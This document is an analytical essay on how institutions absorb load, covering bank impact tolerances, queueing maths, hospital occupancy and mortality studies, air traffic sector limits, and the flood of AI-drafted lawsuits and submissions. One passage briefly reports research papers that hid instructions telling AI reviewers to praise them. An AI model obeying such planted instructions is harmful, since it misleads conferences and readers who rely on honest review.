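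SS1/21 accepts that rapid technological change may cause a firm to miss a tolerance, since improvements take time. This is realistic, but customers would bear the extra risk while firms catch up. Regulators are also giving firms more advice. Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026) reports proposed guidance on preparing for and recovering from cyberattacks. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes separate, non-binding practices for dealing with the shorter time between a flaw's discovery and an attack.

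### Do firms choose limits they can meet?

A bank can comply much more easily with a tolerance of two weeks than with one of two days. Firms can also make compliance easier by leaving a service off the list or testing only mild scenarios. Before the deadline, the FCA observed a wide range of tolerances with "limited rationale" for the point at which harm becomes intolerable. This is what one would expect if firms had chosen convenient limits, though it does not prove that they did.

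The regulators argue that firms should set their own limits because they know their customers and business best, and because boards make better decisions about resilience when they have to choose. This argument is more convincing for a bank's own safety than for harm to its customers. A bank's finances and clients determine how long it can survive an outage, but how long people can go without their wages depends mostly on their savings and whether they have another account. Those probably differ much less from one high-street bank to another. A common benchmark for everyday payments would therefore be reasonable, even if firms could depart from it for good reasons. The regulators preferred to let best practice emerge over time. SS1/21 does mention one outside source of limits, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which can set an impact tolerance for a service.

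Supervisors can challenge the limits that firms choose. Every firm must justify its tolerances in writing, keep each version of that justification for at least six years and show it to the FCA on request. Because every tolerance includes a length of time, supervisors can compare firms that offer the same service. The FCA can tell a firm that its approach is inadequate. If the two still disagree after discussion, the FCA can use its legal powers to require specific steps.

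Supervisors also use CBEST, a programme in which testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. These tests can show whether a firm would stay within its tolerance, but not whether the tolerance is short enough to protect customers. Real outages provide evidence on both questions. If customers suffer lasting harm during a 30-hour outage at a bank with a 48-hour tolerance, the tolerance was too long.

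The FCA says it already expects firms to tell it when they exceed a tolerance, and that new rules on reporting incidents will apply from 18 March 2027. In 2021 it said it would eventually look for a change in the number and type of reported incidents as a sign that the policy was working. Supervisors will therefore need incident records to check limits that firms set largely without such records.

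The Bank of England also runs its own stress tests, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI. The financial authorities are preparing an exercise on how they would coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once. If the Bank sets the scenario, firms cannot make the test easier by choosing a mild one, though they still choose most of their own tolerances.

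## How much work a human-staffed institution can absorb

A court, hospital or benefits office can fail even when all its equipment is working, because more cases arrive than its staff can handle. The load is the number of cases that arrive each week, and the most obvious tolerance limit is the number that staff can finish in that time. Well before an institution reaches that limit, waits become long, and there is evidence that hospital patients become more likely to die.

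### Why people wait even when staff have time to spare

According to Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, A. K. Erlang developed queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in the early twentieth century to work out how much capacity Denmark's telephone system needed. The theory's main measure is utilisation, the share of capacity in use. A clerk who can handle 40 cases a week and receives 36 has a utilisation of 90%.

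This clerk has four free hours a week, but some people will still have to wait, because they come at irregular times and some cases take much longer than others. If five people arrive in quick succession after a quiet morning, the clerk cannot use the morning's idle hours to serve them. No one would have to wait if a case arrived every 67 minutes and took exactly an hour.

In the simplest model, the average wait before the clerk starts on a case is

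average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average time per case

where *u* is the utilisation. To see why, call the average wait *W* and the average time per case *s*. A newcomer waits while the clerk finishes the cases already in the office, so *W* is the average number of those cases multiplied by *s*. That number is itself the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends in the office, *W* + *s*. Since the arrival rate multiplied by *s* is *u*, it follows that *W* = *u*(*W* + *s*), which rearranges to the formula above.

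The table gives average waits, in working hours, for cases that take an hour on average. The last column uses the corresponding formula for ten clerks who share one queue.

| Utilisation | One clerk | Ten clerks sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | under 1 minute |
| 80% | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 19 hours | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 99% | 99 hours | 9 hours 38 minutes |

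When a single clerk goes from being busy 80% of the time to 90%, the work rises by only an eighth, but the wait more than doubles. Waits are much shorter with ten clerks because people wait only when all ten are busy. Green concludes that large hospitals can run fuller than small ones with similar delays. Larger institutions also get less warning of overload. In an office with ten clerks who are busy 90% of the time, a 40-minute wait may not alarm anyone, although a rise of little more than a tenth in cases would overwhelm the office.

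The formula for one clerk assumes that cases arrive one at a time, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. It also assumes that the time each case takes follows an exponential distribution, in which most cases are fairly short and a few are very long. Finally, it assumes that the clerk takes cases in order of arrival, nobody leaves the queue before being served, the queue can grow without limit, and the office has been running in the same way for a long time.

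Several of these assumptions don't hold in real offices. Green notes that the arrival rate usually changes with the time of day, and that many patients come in for the same reason during a flu outbreak. At the same utilisation, more variation makes waits longer. If every case took exactly an hour, the average wait for the single clerk would be half as long. The table is therefore only a rough guide to any real office, but waits generally rise slowly at first and then steeply as utilisation increases.

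### When more cases arrive than staff can finish

Suppose an office can clear 1,000 cases a week and receives 900. It would still keep up if arrivals rose 10%, to 990. If they rose 20%, to 1,080, the backlog would grow by 80 cases a week and reach 4,160 after a year. Someone who applied then would wait more than four weeks. If arrivals fell back to 900, the office could reduce the backlog by only 100 cases a week and would need another 42 weeks to clear it.

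Foster, Hosking and Ziya (2010), in *A Spoonful of Math Helps the Medicine Go Down*, work through a similar problem for an imaginary drug treatment centre. It has 32 beds, admits one patient a day on average and treats each for 28 days, so on average 28 beds are occupied. The centre is full on about a third of days, and patients who have to wait are admitted after about four days on average. Then a local hospital closes its own unit and refers two more patients a week. Treating everyone would now take an average of 36 beds, so with 32 the waiting list would grow without end. Foster and colleagues say the centre needs at least 36 beds, but it needs 37, because 36 would put utilisation at exactly 100% and their own condition for a stable queue requires it to be lower.

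A queue may stop growing because people give up waiting. Hospitals record emergency patients who do this as "left without being seen". Green points out that such departures can keep a queue stable even when demand exceeds capacity. A queue that has stopped growing is therefore weak evidence that an institution is keeping up with demand.

### How overload stays hidden

*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) describes several ways hospitals absorb extra work. They typically plan for 85% to 90% of beds to be occupied on average, which leaves spare beds for busy days. As the spare beds fill up, managers borrow nurses from other wards, hire temporary ones or ask staff to work overtime. British hospitals spent 9.4% of their nursing budget on temporary staff in 2004–05. Managers also cancel planned operations at short notice, and doctors and nurses work harder and treat the sickest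 patients first.

These buffers run out. Patients whose operations are cancelled still need them, and hospitals can hire only so many temporary nurses. Treating the sickest first adds no capacity, so less urgent patients wait longer. Kuntz and colleagues argue that once the buffers are gone, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients. Stress also impairs their memory, attention and judgement, so they make more mistakes.

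Until then, the usual statistics may show nothing wrong. If the office that receives 1,080 cases a week has its staff work 8% longer, its backlog does not grow. If 5% of the staff then fall ill, the office can clear only 1,026 cases a week, and the backlog grows by 54 a week although demand has not changed. Staff could also keep up by spending about 7% less time on each case, but a manager who looked only at the backlog would not notice that they were working less carefully.

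Overtime can make an overloaded clinic appear to have spare capacity. Van Merode, Groot and Somers (2024), in *Slack Is Needed to Solve the Shortage of Nurses*, give the example of a nurse who is scheduled to see patients from 8 a.m. to noon but finishes at 1 p.m., with a total of 30 idle minutes between appointments. The nurse has worked four and a half hours in a session scheduled for four, so utilisation is 112.5%. If the clinic divides by the five hours the session actually lasted, the figure is 90%.

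Van Merode and colleagues also argue that overload reduces capacity over time, because nurses with no slack become ill or leave, and their work falls to those who remain. If 12% of its staff left, an office that could clear 1,000 cases a week could clear only 880, and would fall behind even on its original load of 900.

England relied on many of these buffers at once during the first wave of Covid-19. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* (Mateen, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) reports that hospitals added up to 2,711 beds suitable for mechanical ventilation. National occupancy of such beds never exceeded 62%, but 23 of the 125 hospital trusts (groups of hospitals under one management) ran out of them on at least one day, often while neighbouring trusts had room. Hospitals had also cancelled all non-urgent work. At the lowest point, patients without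 Covid-19 occupied 59% fewer beds than in the months before, so part of the burden fell on people outside hospital.

### A tipping point in German hospitals

Kuntz and colleagues looked for the point at which buffers run out and more patients start to die. They used records from 2004 and 2005 of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, all with one of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia, bleeding in the digestive tract or a broken hip that needed replacing. They followed each patient for up to seven days after admission and recorded the highest occupancy the department had reached so far during the stay.

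They then fitted a line relating occupancy to the risk of death, and let it bend at whatever point best matched the data. The bend came at 92.5% occupancy (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths below that point, but the risk rose steeply above it. The bent line fitted significantly better than a straight one (p = 0.002), and models with more bends or a smooth curve did no better.

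About 17% of the patients had experienced occupancy above 92.5%, and 541 of them died. The researchers attribute 78 of those deaths to high occupancy, which is about one in seven deaths in this group and about one in 55 of all 4,247 deaths in the sample.

The 92.5% is a percentage of the number of patients a department had on its busiest night of the period, not of its beds. The researchers had no reliable count of usable beds in each department, so they divided the number of patients each midnight by that peak. A department that had 40 patients on its busiest night would reach the tipping point at 37. If it had 50 beds, 13 would still be empty. A hospital that measures occupancy by beds therefore cannot use the figure as a limit.

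Busy departments may also send their healthier patients home early, leaving patients who are sicker on average and more likely to die even with equally good care. Kuntz and colleagues corrected for this in two ways and got almost the same tipping point (92.4% by the second method). They also compared each department only with itself and adjusted for patients' age and other illnesses, the month and the day of the week. This is good evidence for an observational study, but the data don't include daily staffing, so some of the effect may come from days when many staff were absent.

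If there is a tipping point, cutting the peaks saves more lives than lowering the average. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that adding 1% more capacity with permanent staff would cost €30.4 million a year across the hospitals they studied and save 22 lives, or about €1.4 million per life. Calling in the extra staff only on days above the tipping point would prevent as many deaths for 43% less. Sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would prevent about a third of the deaths due to high occupancy, because one hospital's peak often comes when a neighbour has room. If risk rose in a straight line with occupancy, moving patients between hospitals would save no lives, because the risk would rise in one as much as it fell in the other.

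### Thresholds that researchers chose in advance

A Swiss study seems to show that the limit differs widely between hospitals. Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, analysed more than 1.1 million stays in 102 hospitals and reported capacity utilization thresholds from 42.1% to 95.9%. Niggli's university press release, *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, describes these as the levels above which the risk of death increases in each hospital.

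The researchers set each hospital's threshold at the 85th percentile of its own occupancy, so that about 15% of its days counted as busy. They did not derive it from the deaths in that hospital. Occupancy was again relative to the busiest day. If a small hospital had 50 patients on its busiest day but no more than 21 on 85% of days, its threshold would be 42%. The threshold is low because the hospital's patient numbers vary so much, not because patients are in danger when it is less than half full. The researchers tried other percentiles and found that the 85th fitted best, but they applied each one to all the hospitals at once.

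The study does support a link between busy days and deaths. Each additional busy day raised a patient's odds of dying within 14 days by 2% (95% interval 1% to 3%). Like the German researchers, Sharma and colleagues had no daily staffing data. They reasonably object to using one threshold for every hospital, because hospitals differ greatly in size and staffing, but their method can't identify each hospital's threshold.

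Many hospitals use a simpler rule of unclear origin, that occupancy should average no more than 85%. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* describes how people have defended it with a simulation of a single pool of 200 medical beds. In the simulation, patients began to have trouble getting a bed at 80% to 85% occupancy, and crises began at around 90%. The result doesn't apply to a whole hospital, which has many separate pools. A children's ward with ten beds needs a larger share of them free than a pool of 200 does, for the same reason that a clerk working alone needs a larger share of spare time than a team of ten.

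### Intensive care during Covid-19

Many intensive care units were unusually full during the pandemic. Two national studies from that time differ on whether there is an occupancy threshold.

Anderegg, Panczak and colleagues (2022), in *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, compared patients' survival with the share of the country's intensive care beds in use during the second wave. Estimated survival at 40 days was 81.5% when half the beds were occupied and 81.0% at 70% occupancy, but 78.2% at 80%. They estimated that 137 people died because occupancy went above 70%, with a 95% interval of 27 to 242.

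The 70% figure is approximate, because the researchers fitted a smooth curve and saw it turn downwards at about that level, but didn't estimate the turning point itself. Occupancy stayed between 51.7% and 78.8%, so the estimate for 80% occupancy lies just outside the data. The researchers also used one national figure for each day, although a patient might have been in a full hospital on a day when national occupancy was low, or the reverse.

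Wilde, Mellan and colleagues (2021) studied 7,133 intensive care patients in 89 English hospital trusts, 37% of whom died (*The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*). Patients admitted when occupancy was above 85% had 23% higher odds of death than those admitted at 45% to 85%, and patients admitted below 45% had 17% lower odds. The 85% boundary came from professional guidance. When the researchers treated occupancy as a continuous measure, they found that the odds of death rose steadily, with no threshold. The odds were 59% higher at 100% occupancy than at 0%, which works out at about 10% higher for every 20 percentage points.

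| Study | What counts as 100% | How deaths change with occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Kuntz and colleagues | The department's busiest night | No detectable change up to 92.5%, then a steep rise |
| Sharma and colleagues | The hospital's busiest day | Higher risk on busy days, with the boundary set by the researchers |
| Anderegg and colleagues | All intensive care beds in the country, including temporary ones | Little change up to about 70%, then a rise |
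| Wilde and colleagues | The trust's beds suitable for ventilation, including temporary ones | A steady rise |

The studies define a full hospital differently, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. In Switzerland, 70% of all intensive care beds, including temporary ones, was about the same number as 85% of the regular beds. Care in temporary beds may also be worse, because non-specialists often have to staff them. This could make deaths rise with occupancy even when many beds are free.

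Intensive care may also have fewer buffers than an ordinary ward. Staff can delay a stable patient's scan by a few hours, but not the care of someone on a ventilator. That might explain the steady rise in England, though not the flat part of the Swiss curve. Patients may also have arrived sicker at busy times. Wilde and colleagues lacked detailed measures of how ill each patient was, but other British data did not suggest that severity changed much over the period.

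The studies support the view that very busy hospitals are more dangerous. Only the German study estimated a threshold and tested it against a linear model, so a planner has little basis for applying that threshold to another country's wards, let alone to a court.

### How many aircraft one controller can handle

Air traffic managers divide the sky into sectors, each handled by a controller or a small team, and set a number of aircraft for each sector that triggers an alert. This lets them spot when a controller may have too much to do without waiting for a crash. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar explain in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* that a sector's capacity usually depends on how many aircraft its controllers can safely manage, not on how much room there is in the sky.

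From 1995, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, calculated the number from a simple workload estimate. It assumed each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's attention. If aircraft spend an average of six minutes in a sector, the controller has 360 seconds, enough for ten aircraft. The table in FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) runs from 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing to 18 for 11 minutes or more. Local managers could adjust the result by up to three aircraft, or by more with wider agreement.

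The FAA's method was weak because it measured the crossing time for each sector but assumed 36 seconds of controller work per aircraft everywhere. Controllers have more to do for each aircraft where two streams of traffic merge. If they needed 50 seconds, they could handle only seven aircraft in a sector that takes six minutes to cross, and a limit of ten would overload them. In a sector where all aircraft fly in the same direction at the same altitude, the same limit might hold back traffic unnecessarily.

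Even the crossing time depended on how analysts measured it. Hanson and colleagues examined 42 sectors around Miami. In one, the average crossing time for a single hour differed from the 12-hour average by 49%. Leaving out aircraft that stayed in a sector for less than a minute, such as those that only clipped a corner, raised the calculated limit by one aircraft on average and by more than three in one sector.

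The FAA replaced the formula with a more detailed model of controllers' workload, developed with the research organisation MITRE. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the old formula did not account for the complexity of traffic in each sector or changes in workload over time. The current rules, in the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, also let managers change a sector's number when storms, turbulence or broken navigation equipment affect how much traffic controllers can handle.

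The number is a warning level that traffic is allowed to exceed. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes a computer system that predicts how many aircraft will be in each sector minute by minute and declares alerts for 15-minute periods. Managers must look at least an hour ahead. They may decide that controllers can cope with a short peak, or they can add a controller or split the sector in two. If that is not enough, they send aircraft around the sector, space them further apart or keep them on the ground. When the same sector triggers alerts day after day, the FAA requires further analysis and may then redraw the sector or spread out the traffic.

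This works because managers know what work is coming and can delay it. A hospital can postpone a planned operation but must admit emergency patients whenever they arrive. Many courts and public offices also have little control over how many cases they receive, even when AI makes cases much quicker to write.

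## What AI-generated submissions do to courts, journals and public offices

Writing a lawsuit, a short story or a research paper used to take so much effort that most people did it only when they had a good reason. Courts, magazines and journals could therefore read most of what they received. AI has removed much of that effort, but people still do most of the reading.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, argue that this is happening to many institutions at once. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories in February 2023. Many submitters had apparently pasted its guidelines into an AI system and sent in the result. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that submissions had reached five times their usual number.

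### Effort as a filter

An example shows how the work of writing a claim filtered out weak ones. Suppose someone without a lawyer needs 40 hours to write a claim, values that time at $20 an hour and pays a court fee of $405. Filing costs $1,205 in all, so a $5,000 claim is worth filing only if the chance of winning is above about 24%. If AI cuts the work to one hour, the cost falls to $425 and the necessary chance to 8.5%, so the court will receive more weak claims.

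A court will also receive more strong claims. A $1,000 claim with a 60% chance of success is worth $600 on average, which was too little to justify the work of filing before AI but is enough now. That work deterred people with small claims and people who wrote slowly, as well as people whose claims had no merit. Shah and Levy set out a fuller model, in which people also choose between hiring a lawyer and doing the work themselves.

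Staff at courts, journals and public offices could keep up with submissions only while writing them took time and effort, and few of these institutions had reason to plan for that to change.

### People without lawyers in American courts

Excluding prisoners' cases, US federal courts averaged 23,210 cases a year with a self-represented party from 2005 to 2022. Shah and Levy count 27,370 in fiscal 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. The numbers of patent and securities cases hardly changed.

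Shah and Levy checked for AI use by running 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and has too few from people without lawyers, who may use AI more.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study overlooks other causes, such as the growth in household debt. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. This explanation doesn't fit the federal figures well, because cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Financial hardship could still lead more people to sue, for example over a foreclosure.

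The objection about federal enforcement is stronger. In 2025 the US government cut back the agencies that had brought consumer and civil rights cases on people's behalf, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. That could explain part of the jump in fiscal 2025, but it cannot explain why filings were already 36% above their old average the year before.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI use in 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. He scored each complaint for even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that AI systems overuse, and set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the share of complaints crossing that threshold rose by 9.8 percentage points overall and by 13.9 points among those that did not use a court's standard form.

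Most American civil cases go to state courts, where AI drafting seems to be more common. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The study excluded debt collection cases (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, 2026). Among complaints from people without lawyers, the share with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 (Cedar News, *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows*, 2026).

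These shares measure how people write their complaints but not how many extra complaints AI has caused. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, and Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* raises AI as a possible reason. AI is unlikely to explain that increase, because Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints from 2023. The growth was in contract disputes, which include the debt cases that companies file in bulk.

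### Australia's workplace tribunal

The Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between Australian workers and employers, normally received just above 30,000 applications a year until 2023. It received 44,075 in the year to June 2025, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, and 44,039 in just the next ten months, to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

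The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, considers AI the only reasonable explanation for most of this growth. He noticed AI-style language in applications, and the rise roughly followed ChatGPT's release. He also tried ChatGPT and found it could prepare an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in less than ten minutes (iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*).

Other evidence supports him. Dismissal claims used to follow the state of the job market, but Gadens notes that the link is no longer clear. By the commission's rough calculation, 84.4% of dismissed employees contested their dismissal in the year to February 2025, up from 75.6% a year earlier (Dynamic Business). A rise in dismissals alone would not raise that percentage. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and related cases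 were using AI to prepare their claims, according to a preliminary study by the commission.

Similar growth elsewhere may have other causes. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases brought by people representing themselves in the year to June 2026, up from 477, but its figures do not show whether AI contributed to the increase (EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026)).

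### Research papers and public comments

Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from about 11,600 for 2025 to about 19,500 for 2026. Pangram's makers classed 1% of the 2026 papers as entirely AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI-generated. The field was also growing quickly. Researchers can also use AI to write code and run experiments without leaving any trace in the text.

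AI's effect on public comments is harder to assess because mass comment campaigns existed before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Officials can group comments that have the same wording, but AI can make this harder by wording each comment differently.

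AI has also made planning objections cheap. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-drafted ones for £45. Councils and offices that answer information requests would need counts from before and after AI tools arrived, like those the courts have, to know how many more submissions they now receive.

### How much of the growth could AI explain?

If submissions rise by 50%, a third of the new total is extra. AI could account for the whole rise only if at least a third of submissions involved AI and enough of the people who used it would not have made a submission without it. The table applies this test to the three institutions with suitable figures.

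| Institution | Rise | Extra submissions as a share of the new total | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, plaintiffs without lawyers | 55% | 35% | 10–14%, from features of the text |
| Fair Work Commission | about 70% | 41% | 40–50%, from the commission's study |
| ICLR | 68% | 40% | 9% more than half AI-written, from a detector |

The comparison is rough, partly because the AI share for federal courts covers only civil rights and some other cases under federal law. Detectors also miss people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves. Even so, detectable AI text accounts for less than half of the rise in the federal courts and at the conference. In Australia, AI could explain nearly all of the rise, but only if most applicants who used AI would not have applied without it. Some surely would have, so Hatcher's conclusion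 is plausible but probably too strong.

### Delay

The clearest evidence of delay comes from Australia's Fair Work Commission. In May 2026 its general manager said that the growth in cases, together with AI, tight budgets and staffing problems, was directly affecting the commission's ability to resolve disputes on time (Fair Work Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026)). The statement gives no estimate of how much of the delay was due to AI.

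American federal courts show no such delay yet. Shah and Levy find that they close about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. But these cases now average 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. There are also more of these cases, so by mid-2025 the total number of entries per court was 158% above its earlier average. Entries in cases with lawyers on both sides rose too, by 23%. As in crowded hospitals, staff may be absorbing the extra work in ways that the usual statistics don't show.

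Self-represented cases can also take more work than other cases. Australia's Federal Court says they can generate two to three times as many hearings, orders and messages. In December 2025 they made up 552 of the 2,850 cases before its judges, or 19%. At that rate, they would account for roughly 32% to 42% of this activity.

In October 2026 Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, wrote that courts were receiving long, incomprehensible submissions, at least some of which she suspected were AI-generated. She called judges "a limited human resource" and warned that they would not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument was baseless (Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Her account is informed testimony, but it doesn't measure how much these submissions delay the courts.

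### Worse decisions

By April 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts caught AI-generated errors in material put before them and penalised people for it. About 800 of these cases were in the United States (OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026)).

Courts do not always catch false citations in time. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted a lawyer-drafted order that cited nonexistent cases. A legal expert quoted in Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* expects more such mistakes where busy judges rely on lawyers to draft orders. The immediate cause in Georgia was one lawyer's false citations, not a flood of filings, although a heavy workload makes such errors harder to spot.

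It is still unknown whether the extra volume has made decisions worse. Outcomes in self-represented federal cases have changed only modestly. Among cases resolved within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. But a stable mix of outcomes doesn't show whether judges decided each case correctly.

### Genuine cases crowded out

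The clearest documented example of crowding out is *Clarkesworld*. When it closed to submissions, it shut out every author, including those who wrote their own stories. In federal courts, if the new cases were taking judges' time away from people with lawyers, those people's cases should last longer. Shah and Levy find little change in how long they last, so any crowding out is so far too small to show up in that measure.

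The people being sued also bear the cost. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm that defends employers, according to which US lawsuits by workers without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. An employer may have to pay a lawyer to answer a claim that took a few minutes to write, even if the court soon dismisses it.

### Closing the door, charging fees and setting caps

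An institution can respond by lowering its load or raising its capacity. Closing to submissions removes the load entirely. *Clarkesworld* did this, then reopened within a month with a way of separating human from AI stories that it considers adequate, though Schneier and Sanders caution that nobody knows how long the method will keep working. The research archive arXiv closed only partly. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, which leaves the screening to those venues' reviewers. Courts can't close in this way because they cannot refuse cases wholesale.

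A fee puts back some of the cost that AI removed. In the earlier example, the $405 fee was a third of the cost of filing before AI and is 95% of it now. Yet the existing fee has not prevented the surge. Courts let people who cannot afford the fee file without paying in advance, and Cohen-Sasson reports that the share of plaintiffs who did so fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Together with his filing counts, this implies that the number of cases in which the plaintiff paid the fee rose by roughly 70%.

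A higher fee would probably discourage more people, but its effect would depend on the size of the claim and the claimant's wealth, not on the claim's merit. A deposit that the court returns if a claim passes a first review would be fairer to people with good cases, though they would still have to find the money first. The Fair Work Commission has used a narrower penalty. It ordered a man who had relied heavily on AI to pay A$1,230 towards his former employer's later costs because he continued with his claim after a warning about its prospects, not because he had used AI. Such orders could discourage hopeless claims without charging everyone, but staff have to read a claim before they can give the warning.

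Limits on submissions per person reduce the load much only if a few people send a large share of the submissions. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025. One researcher had sent more than 40 in a single round, but the agency said relatively few exceeded six a year, so the limit can remove only a small part of the load. A similar limit would do little in federal courts. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who appeared in his sample for the first time, compared with 70% of the unflagged complaints. Even a limit of one complaint per person would therefore remove only about a fifth of the flagged complaints.

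Identity checks have a similar weakness. They would have stopped most of the fake comments of 2017, because one person could not have posed as millions, but they would not stop a million real people from each submitting a letter written by a chatbot. They may also deter people who are afraid to give their names.

British freedom of information law limits the staff time a public body must spend on a request, but not the number of requests it can receive. A central government department can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 24 hours of staff time. For most other public bodies, the limit is 18 hours. They can also combine the time needed for similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from the same person or from people acting together. This keeps one request from taking up a whole office, but many small requests from unconnected people can still overload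 it.

### Detectors and disclosure rules

Detectors are an uncertain way to turn away AI text without burdening anyone else. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is full of stock phrases, which leave fewer clues about who wrote it. To calibrate their estimates, the researchers compared new filings with ones that contained invented cases, where someone had almost certainly used AI.

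Georgetown Law adds that AI detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than they flag native speakers. People can also evade detectors by rewording AI text, which reduced detection from 70.3% to 4.6% in one study Georgetown cites.

Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether a claim is valid. If Santa Clara's courts rejected every complaint with signs of AI, they would turn away almost three quarters of those from people without lawyers. Magazines that want only human writing have a better reason to use detectors, because they object to the use of AI itself.

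Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has instead required people to disclose how they used AI and to check that their documents are accurate and relevant. The rule restores a little of the effort that AI removed, without banning AI. It is too recent for anyone to know its effect. Penalties for false citations are an older deterrent, and in early 2026 a federal court ordered one Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. But Charlotin says false citation cases are still increasing.

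### Using AI to read faster

The most promising figures on capacity come from Los Angeles, where the court is working with Stanford on AI that helps people check the documents in debt claims. In preliminary evaluations, checks done with AI had 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than checks done without it (Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026)). If staff saved that much time on all their work, an office that could handle 1,000 cases a week could handle about 1,490. That would be enough for a 40% rise in cases but not for a 55% rise. Checking standard debt documents is probably easier to speed up than hearing witnesses or deciding a disputed question of law.

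Courts could also raise capacity by hiring, but only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a special screening process, and letting judges use AI more. They say current guidance bars federal judges from using it to draft opinions. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once.

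AI screening can fail in new ways. In 2025 journalists found research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. Reviewers may also delegate more of their work to AI than an institution intends. Pangram's makers classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. If they were right, the conference had less human reviewing capacity than its number of reviews suggested. Software maintainers, who now receive many AI-written vulnerability reports, must also decide how much of the reading to automate.

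### Who would a limit shut out?

Some of the new volume comes from people the old system excluded. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rich have always been able to pay someone to write for them, and think AI should give everyone that help. AI can also help those who read the submissions. Federal magistrate judge Maritza Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026).

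A well-written complaint can still be a weak case. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged cited more law than the others, but among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the rest. He distinguishes being able to draft a complaint from being able to get a remedy. The fall in fee waivers suggests that the new plaintiffs are not mainly the very poorest, though someone who can pay the $405 fee may still be unable to afford a lawyer.

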